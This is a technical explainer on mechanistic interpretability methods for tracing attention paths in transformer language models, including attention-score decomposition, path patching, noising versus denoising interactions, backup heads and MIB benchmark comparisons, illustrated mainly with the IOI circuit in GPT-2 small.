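The residual stream is a sum, so a single run of the model is enough to measure how much each component contributed to a later one. This needs no patching and often no corrupted prompt. The methods differ mainly in what they follow through an attention head.

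| Method | Follows through attention | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | Values | How attention patterns form, and whether a contribution helps or hurts |
| Decomposition of attention matrices | Queries and keys | What the head copies through its values |
| UNPACK | Queries, keys and values | A measured split between the three |
| Attribution graphs, original form | Values, between trained features | How attention patterns form, and whatever the features fail to capture |

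The information flow routes method starts from the output and divides each vector in the residual stream among the components that wrote it, then does the same for the components with large shares. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) point out that the shares have no sign, so a head that suppresses a name looks the same as one that promotes it. They also point out that the method takes attention weights as given, so it can show that head 9.9 copied from "Mary" but misses the effect of the S-Inhibition heads on that head's query.

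#### Decomposing an attention score

The missing step is to explain why a head attends where it does. Before the softmax, the score for attention from position $t$ to position $s$ depends on the two residual streams and a single matrix, $\Omega$, which combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits that matrix into separate directions:

$$x_t^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_t^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s)$$

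Each term is the product of the query side's component along $u_k$, the key side's component along $v_k$, and a fixed weight $\sigma_k$. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that in GPT-2 small, 20 or fewer of the 64 terms typically account for the score, and often only two or three do. Head 8.6 repeatedly uses about six terms, while head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly uses one.

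Almost every earlier head writes something that affects the query of head 10.0, so a list of contributors to the full score is too long to be useful. Franco and Crovella filtered out most of this noise by counting only what each head wrote along the few important directions, and head 8.6 then stood out. They repeated this step backwards from the three main Name Movers over 256 prompts. Of the heads in the most frequent connections, 52% belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit's heads. Some of the extra heads may also contribute to the behaviour, since subtracting the signal for a traced edge usually lowered the logit difference. The trace left out MLP blocks.

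*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refines the method into ACC++. Each candidate pairs one component with one direction, and the components include MLP outputs and token embeddings. ACC++ ranks the candidates with integrated gradients, then removes them one by one, starting with the highest-ranked and recalculating the softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Each removed candidate becomes an edge in the graph.

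The earlier version used the scores before the softmax, so it included components that raised the score for every token and therefore had little effect on the weights. On IOI, the new version reduced the average graph from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

An edge in these graphs explains where a head attends, but that attention may not affect the answer. The recursion also follows only queries and keys, so the induction heads that feed the *values* of the S-Inhibition heads would appear only if they also influence where the S-Inhibition heads attend. Because the method uses no corrupted prompt, a graph includes everything that makes a head attend to "Mary", such as the fact that "Mary" is a name, and not just the information that distinguishes her from John.

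#### UNPACK

UNPACK, the method in *Every Component is a Lookup*, follows all three attention inputs. It first measures how much each component adds to the answer's logit, and treats that amount as credit. For a head, it splits the credit among the tokens the head attended to, then among the earlier components that wrote the relevant queries, keys and values. For an MLP block, it assigns the credit to the components that activated the block's neurons. It repeats this back to the token embeddings and outputs a list of complete paths, each with a sign and a label for every attention input.

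Chen and colleagues tried versions of this on 100 IOI prompts. Apart from the artificial start token, the right name received the most credit in 38% to 58% of prompts with versions that followed only keys, and in 98% to 99% with versions that followed queries, keys and values. They also looked for the connections in Wang and colleagues' circuit. S-Inhibition heads appeared among the query inputs of the Name Movers every time, with a median rank of 1. The value inputs expected for the S-Inhibition heads and the key inputs expected for the induction heads appeared in at least 95% of cases.

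These ranks apply only when the researcher already knows which input to look at. Without that restriction, the S-Inhibition heads fell to a median rank of 4 among the inputs of the Name Movers. MLP blocks and early heads accumulate a lot of credit because many paths pass through them. The three-input versions also split credit equally among queries, keys and values by assumption, so UNPACK can suggest which head feeds a query, but not whether the query matters more than the value. The study tested only IOI, so it is unclear how well the method works when nobody knows the answer in advance.

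#### Attribution graphs

MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a path through an MLP block hard to interpret. To build an attribution graph, researchers train a replacement for the MLP blocks that uses sparse features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to Texas and another to requests for a capital city. The graph shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt.

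The features make these graphs easier to read than a list of heads, but they require training for each model and only approximate its MLP blocks. In their original form, the graphs also hold every attention weight at its recorded value, so they can show information about Dallas reaching the last token, but not why a head attended to "Dallas".

ACC++ is better suited to questions about attention itself. Franco and colleagues used it on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" to trace how Gemma-2 2B connected "state" with "containing", and then "containing" with "Dallas". Supporting a claim about a later head's query requires that kind of trace or a gradient score for the query input.

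### Why good edges may not make a good path

Most of these methods score edges, and joining the strongest edges can produce a path that carries nothing. Suppose heads A1 and A2 both feed head B, which feeds heads C1 and C2. A1 sends B a signal of 2 about the name, A2 sends B a signal of 2 about the position, and B passes on both. C1 uses only the name, C2 uses only the position, and each adds what it reads to the logit difference. The path A1→B→C2 then carries nothing, even though each of its edges has an effect of 2.

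Corrupting any one of the four edges lowers the logit difference by 2, so all four look equally good. The paths are not equal:

| Path | Effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|
| A1 → B → C1 | 2 |
| A1 → B → C2 | 0 |
| A2 → B → C1 | 0 |
| A2 → B → C2 | 2 |

#### Isolating Path Effects

The single-path method mentioned in the discussion of path patching addresses this problem. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, call it Isolating Path Effects. For a path through components $a$, $b$ and $c$, it calculates

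$$\Delta_a = f_a(x_a') - f_a(x_a)$$
$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$
$$\Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c)$$

where $f$ is what a component computes, $x$ is its clean input and $x_a'$ is the corrupted input of the first component. Only $\Delta_c$ goes into the final residual stream. Every component keeps all its other inputs clean, so the result belongs to this path alone. For A1 → B → C2, the change at B concerns only the name, C2 doesn't respond to it, and the score is 0.

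There are too many paths to score them all, so the search starts at the output and extends a path backwards only while its score stays above a threshold. This assumes that no extension has a larger effect than the partial path it came from, which is false when effects cancel. If one head adds 3 to the output of a later component B and another subtracts 3, the partial path from B scores 0, and the search stops before it reaches either head.

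On IOI in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in the known circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. It did much worse in Qwen-2.5, which has more layers. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search explored too few paths there, and suggest lowering the threshold or increasing the budget.

#### Keeping token positions separate

Summing edge scores over token positions can also distort the ranking. An edge that scores +100 at one token and −100 at another totals 0, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. An edge that scores 1.5 at each of two tokens ranks above one that scores 2 at a single token, even though the second has the larger effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small. Letting scores cancel across positions replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when using different samples of prompts.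 Favouring edges with small effects at many positions replaced 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for different prompt samples.

Position-aware edge attribution patching gives every edge a separate score at each position. It also adds edges that cross positions through a head's query, key or value. To score one of these added edges, it replaces a single query, key or value vector and recalculates the head's output exactly, including the softmax. It uses the gradient only from that output onwards. In the earlier example where $d$ falls from 6 to −6, this would capture the whole change in attention, and any remaining error would come from later components.

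Haklay and colleagues give prompts of different lengths a common set of positions with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", in the same order. They had a language model write and apply the schemas, and the results improved when they told it which tokens most affected the answer. The position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

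The IOI sentences in the running example come in two name orders, so a schema that labels the names by role would put the same label in different places. The two orders need separate searches, or labels like "first name" and "second name" that don't depend on role.

### Comparing search methods on MIB

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests search methods on a shared set of tasks: IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Its models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, which is small by current standards. Each method submits circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The benchmark gives everything outside a circuit its corrupted value and calculates

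$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and "empty" means that every edge is corrupted. MIB combines the nine results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

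CPR and CMD can rate the same circuit differently. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the empty circuit has −3.5, and a circuit without the Negative Name Movers reaches 4.9. Its faithfulness is (4.9 + 3.5)/7 = 1.2, which scores higher than a perfect match on CPR but counts as an error of 0.2 on CMD. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding components that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does. CMD is therefore the better choice for tracing suppression as well as promotion.

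These are results for IOI from the benchmark's 2025 shared task, with some baselines from Brunello and colleagues:

| Search method | GPT-2 small, CMD | GPT-2 small, CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
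| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |
| Isolating Path Effects | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Stable-edge selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |

A single curve can't have both a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02, because if the area under the curve is 2.30, the area between the curve and 1 is at least 1.30. The two columns must describe different circuits from the same search. This can happen if edges are ranked by signed score for one measure and by absolute score for the other.

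The last two rows list submissions that build on gradient scores. Stable-edge selection recalculates EAP-IG scores on resampled prompts and discards edges whose sign keeps changing. The hybrid ensemble averages three kinds of gradient score with edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure, and they did not compare running times.

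Integrated gradients help a great deal on IOI in Qwen-2.5, but plain EAP did better on the harder science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, with a CMD of 0.18 against 0.22 and 0.37 for the two EAP-IG versions. Exact patching can also produce a poor circuit. It scored 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, possibly because it measures each edge with the rest of the model intact, while MIB runs the chosen edges with almost everything else corrupted.

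More recent methods score higher on CPR, but their scores are ambiguous in the same way. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution, also from 2026. On MIB's public test set, Matryoshka Attribution leads on CPR and JuntaLearner leads on CMD. According to the paper, most of the CPR lead comes from overshoot, meaning circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This analysis comes from a competitor, but it fits how CPR works.

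MIB measures little about whole paths. To enter the benchmark, Brunello and colleagues had to convert their path scores into edge scores by adding up the scores of all the paths that use each edge. This discards information about which edges work together, so a method with an excellent MIB score can still suggest A1 → B → C2 even if those two edges don't work together.

### From a list of candidates to a path test

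A quick search followed by exact tests is usually feasible. For GPT-2 small and 200 pairs of prompts, plain EAP takes 600 passes, and path patching the 50 best edges takes another 20,400. Evidence from Llama-3.1-70B suggests that such a list should include most of the largest effects and is most likely to miss those involving saturated queries and keys. If the claim involves where a head attends, candidates from a position-aware search or from ACC++ are worth adding.

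Edges with negative scores should stay on the list, because a path may work by suppressing an answer. Resampling the prompts, which worked on MIB, is also useful here. For example, a researcher could resample 100 times and drop any edge whose score changes sign in more than five samples. With single-prompt traces, a researcher could instead count how often each edge appears. Franco and Crovella omitted edges that occurred fewer than 65 times in 256 prompts.

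The next step is to look for edges on the list that form a chain. For example, if the list includes the edge from head 5.5 to the value of head 8.6 and the edge from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9, the whole chain is worth testing.

The prompts used for the search also limit what we can conclude from the candidates. Circuits vary with the method and the sample, and a sample that mixes tasks can hide this variation. For example, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found an EAP-IG circuit in GPT-2 that scored 0.63 on both IOI and a sequence-completion task, although the circuit for sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on IOI.

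## Checking that the effect really runs along the path

Three tests check whether a candidate path carries the effect:

1. Removal: in a clean run, corrupt the signal on the path alone. If the behaviour weakens, the model needed the path.
2. Restoration: in a corrupted run, put the clean signal on the path alone. If the behaviour returns, the path is enough to bring it back.
3. Mediator freezing: corrupt the sender for the whole model, but hold the middle component at its clean value. If the sender now does less damage, part of its effect ran through that component.

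In the earlier toy example, A outputs 2, B outputs 1.5 times what it receives from A, and the logit difference is A + B = 5. All three tests assign the same effect to the route through B:

| Test | What the experimenter does | Logit difference | Effect through B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Clean run, with B receiving A's corrupted value | 5 falls to 2 | 3 |
| Restoration | Corrupted run, with B receiving A's clean value | 0 rises to 3 | 3 |
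| Freezing | A corrupted everywhere, B held at 3 | 5 falls to 3, not 0 | 3 |

They agree because this model is linear. In a real transformer they often disagree, and why they disagree can matter more than any single score.

### Removal and restoration on the same heads

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, scored both requirements on the same sets of heads. Their prompts to Pythia-410M contained 200 symbols, some B and some C, followed by 50 copies of A. They compared prompts with 150 Bs to prompts with 50 and measured the logit difference between two answer words, "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct. The behaviour is the count effect $\Delta$, the amount by which the logit difference changes with the number of Bs. The scores are

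$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - G|}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the count effect that remains after setting the heads' outputs to zero, and $G$ is the shift towards the other count's answer after replacing the heads' outputs with their averages for that count.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 with many Bs and 1 with few, so $\Delta = 2$. If ablation changes these values to 2.4 and 2.0, the remaining effect is 0.4 and removal is 0.8. If outputs from the many-B prompt raise the few-B prompt's logit difference from 1 to 2.5, $G$ is 1.5 and recovery is 0.75. Raising it to 4 would overshoot the many-B value by 1, and recovery would drop to 0.5.

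Each score can mislead when used alone. An ablation that breaks the model and leaves both prompts at 0 gets a perfect removal score, even though it doesn't show what information the heads carry. Patching a head can also shift the answer even if other heads would preserve the count effect with that head removed.

The table gives recovery for many-B outputs in few-B prompts. The controls are random heads from the same layers.

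| Order of the symbols | Heads | Removal | Recovery | Removal, random heads | Recovery, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.998 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| Bs last | 12 | 0.655 | 0.765 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.937 | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.813 | 0.069 | 0.061 |

With the Bs last, removing all 12 heads left about a third of the count effect. Removing the 12 heads chosen by a simpler selection rule eliminated more of the effect (0.704), but those heads restored less of it (0.648 against 0.759, averaged over both directions). Testing only removal would therefore have favoured the simpler rule's heads.

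Recovery scores also don't have to add up to 1. In the Bs-last case, patching only where the heads attended gave a recovery of 0.72, and patching only what they wrote gave 0.61. The sum is 1.33, so the two contributions overlap or depend on each other.

Li and colleagues intervened on whole head outputs at the final token, so their scores don't identify a path. Computing the same two scores for a path requires path patching in both directions, first with corrupted values along the path in a clean run, then with clean values along it in a corrupted run.

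### Freezing the middle component

Path patching lets the sender's change reach the answer only through the receiver. Freezing the receiver blocks that route and leaves all the others open. The mediated fraction is the share of the effect that disappears under freezing, calculated like the "share lost" in the severed-MLP test. In the toy example, it is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

Holding a component fixed changes the computation even if the sender's signal never passes through it, so the test needs control components. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) first used path patching to confirm that four later heads receive a signal from an early head, Head 3. It then set Head 3 to zero while freezing all four receivers at their clean outputs. In the fifth of the data most affected by dust, freezing the receivers removed only 3.0% of Head 3's effect, with an interval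 from −0.6% to 6.4%. Freezing four control heads in the same blocks instead increased the effect by 4.1%.

The four edges may be real, but together they carry almost none of Head 3's effect. Path patching tested them one at a time, so it couldn't show this. The rest of the effect might run through MLP layers, many heads with small contributions, or directly to the output.

Freezing also has a counterpart called replay. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) patches an early attention layer and tests whether the effect depends on where later "decision heads" attend. The freezing test keeps the early patch but holds the decision heads to their original attention patterns, which shows whether the change in attention is needed. The replay test leaves the early layer untouched and gives the decision heads the patterns that the patch had produced, which shows whether the change is enough. The decision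 heads' patterns carried a substantial part of the effect, while a set of auxiliary heads generally carried less. The paper also notes that a head at or before the patched layer can't mediate the effect, so freezing one should change nothing, which makes a convenient check on the code.

A sender can affect a receiver even when the direct edge between them carries nothing. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), replacing the first block's output lowered a later head's attention to a repeated word from 0.93 to 0.68 in a model with 160 million parameters, with similar effects in two larger models. But changing only what the head received directly from the first block had an effect of exactly 0.0 in all three. The researchers conclude that the information passes through components in between. A misplaced hook would also produce exactly zero, so a test like this should include an edge with a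 known effect.

### Why noising and denoising disagree

Removal is a noising experiment and restoration is a denoising one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two experiments measure different quantities, which four runs of the model can separate. In the table, "everything else" means all routes that bypass the component. Later components respond freely in every run.

| Run | Everything else | Component | Symbol | Example |
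|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | $Y_{11}$ | 3.500 |
| Noised | clean | corrupted | $Y_{10}$ | 3.206 |
| Denoised | corrupted | clean | $Y_{01}$ | 2.575 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | $Y_{00}$ | 0.000 |

Noising measures $N = Y_{11} - Y_{10}$, and denoising measures $D = Y_{01} - Y_{00}$. The interaction effect is the difference between them:

$$I = N - D = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

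Rearranging gives $N = D + I$, so noising measures the component's effect with everything else corrupted (the pure indirect effect) plus an interaction.

The example uses the measured effects of head 9.9, a Name Mover. The clean and corrupted values of 3.5 and 0 are illustrative, since only the differences matter. Restoring the head in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575. The interaction is −2.281, so removing the head from a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294, because other parts of the clean model make up for most of the loss.

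The pure indirect effect is a path-specific effect in which clean values travel only along chosen connections and every other connection carries its corrupted value. Path patching in a clean run instead corrupts the chosen path and leaves the others clean, so its result includes the interaction between that path and the rest of the model. An experimenter can measure this interaction using the same four runs, with the path in place of the component.

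The size and sign of the interaction depend on a head's role. These results come from 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt containing three unrelated names:

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
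| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Noising alone would make head 9.6 seem harmful to the task, while heads 8.6 and 5.5 would seem irrelevant under denoising alone. Restoring head 8.6 has no effect because it steers the Name Movers towards "Mary", and the corrupted prompt contains no "Mary" for them to copy. A restoration test of this path should therefore swap the names, so that both stay in the prompt. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads under that corruption recovered the whole logit difference, as described earlier.

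#### When the interaction is large

Suppose the logit difference is the component's output multiplied by the signal from everything else. If corruption changes the component's output from 2 to 0 and the other signal from 3 to 0, the four runs give 6, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction is 6. If corruption instead reduces them to 1 and 1.5, the runs give 6, 3, 3 and 1.5, and the interaction is 1.5. Halving both changes therefore cuts the interaction to a quarter. If the two signals were added rather than multiplied, the interaction would be zero in both cases.

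More generally, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the size of the component's change, times the size of the change in everything else, times the maximum curvature of the function from the residual stream to the answer. Prompts that differ only slightly should therefore give similar results in both directions. The correlation between the noising and denoising rankings of heads follows this pattern:

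| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, singular changed to plural or the reverse | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

High agreement doesn't make a corruption better for every purpose. Noising with swapped names would leave all four induction heads outside the top 26, although one of them, head 5.5, ranks second with unrelated names.

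#### Interactions between groups of heads

The IOI circuit has 26 heads. Replacing their outputs with values from the unrelated-name prompts lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads explain the difference. Replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact. Once the circuit's outputs have been replaced, these heads push towards the wrong name, so replacing them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore not a share of a fixed total, since the share here would be 129%.

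The drop from replacing two heads together equals the sum of their separate drops plus a cross-interaction. Replacing head 5.5 alone causes a drop of 1.082, and replacing head 8.6 alone causes a drop of 1.214. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so replacing both causes a drop of 1.793. A chain should produce a negative cross-interaction, because once head 5.5 is replaced, head 8.6 has less to pass on. All 36 pairs that combine an S-Inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative cross-interaction.

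A positive cross-interaction can mean that two heads are redundant, so each matters more without the other. But the S-Inhibition heads also have positive cross-interactions with the Negative Name Movers, which do less harm without them. For example, without head 8.6, head 10.7 does only half as much harm (−0.62, down from −1.25). Interpreting the sign of a cross-interaction therefore requires knowing the sign of each head's own effect.

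### Backup heads and self-repair

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to make up for a component that an experimenter has removed. Heads that take over in this way are called backup heads, and they can make an important path look unnecessary.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this on the IOI task. Removing the three main Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85, three times the drop without freezing.

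Backups are harder to find than to freeze because a completely dormant backup has no effect in the intact model, so testing that component alone cannot distinguish it from an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the Name Movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model.

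As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth and in the damage they caused. Removing these sets instead gave 40%, worse than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular. Changes in layer normalisation don't explain the result either, because with normalisation frozen, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and the ranking improved.

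"Backup" may still be too broad a label. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from prompts with unrelated names as replacements, and found that three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers had about the same effect with or without the Name Movers. The effects of others changed a lot. Removing head 10.2 lowered task performance by 0.05 normally and by 0.31 without the Name Movers, while head 11.2 switched from hurting the task to helping it.

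#### Backups or counterweights?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some later components, which it calls counterweights, always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like self-repair even though, on this account, nothing has switched on.

To test this, they varied the signal gradually. On their scale, a dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the clean value, 0 is halfway between the values for the two answers, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise at some point, while a counterweight should follow a straight line:

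$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

where $E$ is the component's contribution to the right answer. With $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$, the contribution is −1.0 at the clean value, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2.0 at the opposite value.

Ahmad and colleagues tested individual neurons and directions in four models that judged statements true or false. Of the 81 that could respond to the signal, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at other doses between −1 and 1 fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

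The results for the true-or-false task come from components chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth, so they may not represent self-repair in general. But the account fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' contribution grew steadily as more Name Movers were removed. The backups already contributed 0.57 before any removal, so as a group they weren't dormant.

The dose scale also shows how much the choice of replacement matters. The earlier head writes 12 when "Mary" is right and 8 when "John" is. On a "Mary" prompt, replacing 12 with the mean of 10 gives a dose of 0, replacing it with 8 gives −1, and replacing it with zero gives −5, far beyond the value that indicates "John". The apparent repair could therefore differ greatly between these experiments on the same model.

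Cutting a single path may cause less repair than removing a whole head. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing a set of retrieval heads increased the contribution of selected backup heads. Removing only the direct signal from the retrieval heads to those backup heads left the backups' contribution almost unchanged or slightly lower. A path test and a full ablation can therefore disagree simply because they cause different amounts of repair.

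### The four-point test

Patching one component at a time can also miss how two components combine. Suppose head A outputs $a$, head B copies it so that $b = a$, and both are 2 on the clean prompt. Two possible rules for the logit difference are

- Rule 1: $a + b$
- Rule 2: $a + b + (a-2)(b-a)$

| Experiment | $a$ | $b$ | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch A, let B respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
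| Patch B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The extra term in Rule 2 is always zero in the first three experiments, so they can't distinguish the rules, but the fourth can. Under Rule 2, changing B from 2 to 0 lowers the result by 2 when A is clean but raises it by 2 when A has changed.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how common such blind spots are when the connections between components are linear. For rules made of polynomial terms up to the third degree, single-component patching leaves 30.0% of the dimensions undetermined with two components and 71.4% with five. In the 185 runs of real models they analysed, the blind spot was never complete. But in 171 of those runs, patching both components together made the interaction suggested by the connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square.

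Their four-point test checks directly whether B's effect stays the same after A changes:

$$T = Y(\text{A changed, B changed}) - Y(\text{A changed, B clean}) - Y(\text{A clean, B changed}) + Y(\text{A clean, B clean})$$

The experimenter sets B's output in every run instead of letting B respond to A. In the example, Rule 1 gives 0 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 0, and Rule 2 gives 0 + 2 − 2 + 4 = 4.

In GPT-2 small, Kadu and colleagues paired each S-Inhibition head with each main Name Mover. In the median run, $T$ had a typical size of 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's own typical effect. The largest value in each run had a median of 17.4%. To a good approximation, a Name Mover's output therefore adds the same amount to the answer whether or not an S-Inhibition head has changed. A model fitted to predict $T$ from single patches did far worse than guessing zero, with a median error of 7.45 logits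 compared with 0.010.

This result is compatible with the large interaction for head 9.9 because Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted everything that bypasses the head, whereas Kadu and colleagues changed one S-Inhibition head. Fixing the Name Mover's output blocks the route through which S-Inhibition heads would steer it, so the result doesn't test whether they do. The small value of $T$ supports reusing the Name Mover's measured effect in a larger account of the path, but testing the steering still requires path patching.

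It is also unclear whether the small interaction is specific to this edge. The replication on new prompts compared the S-Inhibition heads with four early heads that have no known role in the task. All 281 of the main measurements were more than ten times the numerical noise, but only 111 of the 268 control measurements were, so Kadu and colleagues left the comparison unresolved. Cleaner measurements wouldn't fully settle it, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so any difference could come from depth instead of role.

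### Unnatural activations and dormant routes

A patch can also change the answer through a route that the model never normally uses. The risk is greatest when an experimenter replaces only part of an activation, such as its value along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the problem with a small network, and a similar one shows how it arises. An input $x$ of 1 or −1 feeds three units:

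- Unit 1 equals $x$ but has no connection to the output.
- Unit 2 is always 0 but would add twice its value to the output.
- Unit 3 equals $x$ and adds its value to the output.

The input actually reaches the output through unit 3. Suppose we patch a run with $x = 1$ along the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally, using values from a run with $x = -1$. Unit 1 differs by −2 between the runs and unit 2 by 0, so the patch changes each by −1. Unit 2 is now −1, and the output falls from 1 to −2 + 1 = −1. The patch seems to have transferred the input perfectly, but it did so by activating unit 2, which is 0 in both unpatched runs. Replacing units 1 and 2 completely would leave the output at 1.

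One simple check is therefore to compare the partial patch with a patch of the whole component. In an IOI example cited by *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching one direction in an MLP block lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole block raised it by 8%. But a direction that the original researchers considered genuine also had a larger effect than the full patch, so a mismatch suggests that a direction isn't genuine but doesn't prove it. A second check is to patch only the part of the direction that later layers can read. In the small network that part is unit 2, which is 0 on every input, so the effect disappears.

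Replacing a head's whole output with its value from another prompt is safer, because the head does produce that value, but combining it with the current prompt's other activations can still create a state that no natural prompt produces. Suppose a neuron outputs $p + q - 1$ when this is positive and 0 otherwise, and every natural prompt has either $p = 1$ or $q = 1$ but not both. Copying $p = 1$ into a prompt with $q = 1$ activates the neuron, which no natural prompt does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a network in which such a neuron reverses the decision. Moving the patched activation back into the natural range returns the neuron's output to 0 and removes the effect.

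Software can flag some of these cases. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score responses, records a component's activations in clean runs and measures how far a patched activation lies from their mean, relative to their usual spread. By default it flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged patch as suspicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. A distance threshold of 2 may be too low for vectors with many values. If a head's 64 output values followed a normal distribution, natural activations would have a typical distance of about 8. A better threshold would be based on clean activations that were not used to estimate the mean and spread. In path patching, the same check is useful for the receiver's input, because it combines values from different prompts.

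### Reading the results together

"Large" and "small" in this table are relative to matched controls.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, restoration and freezing all have large effects | The path carries much of the effect on these prompts | Test whether it is specific |
| Removal large, restoration small | The path needs other information that the corrupted prompt lacks, or removal caused general damage | Use a closer corrupted prompt, or restore the missing information too |
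| Removal small, restoration large | Other routes can do the same job | Repeat removal with suspected backups frozen at their clean values |
| Removal and restoration large, freezing small | The path works, but the sender's effect can also reach the answer by other routes | Freeze more receivers, including MLP blocks |
| Sender affects the receiver, but the direct edge has no effect | The signal passes through components in between, or the code has an error | Test an edge with a known effect, then look for relays |
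| Removal and restoration both small | The path may be irrelevant, or it may be a dormant backup | Remove the main route and test again |
| A partial patch has a larger effect than a full one | The patch may have woken a dormant route | Patch only the part that later layers can read |
| The four-point result is large | The receiver's effect depends on the sender's state | Report its effect separately for each state |

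## Comparing the path with control heads, layers and prompts

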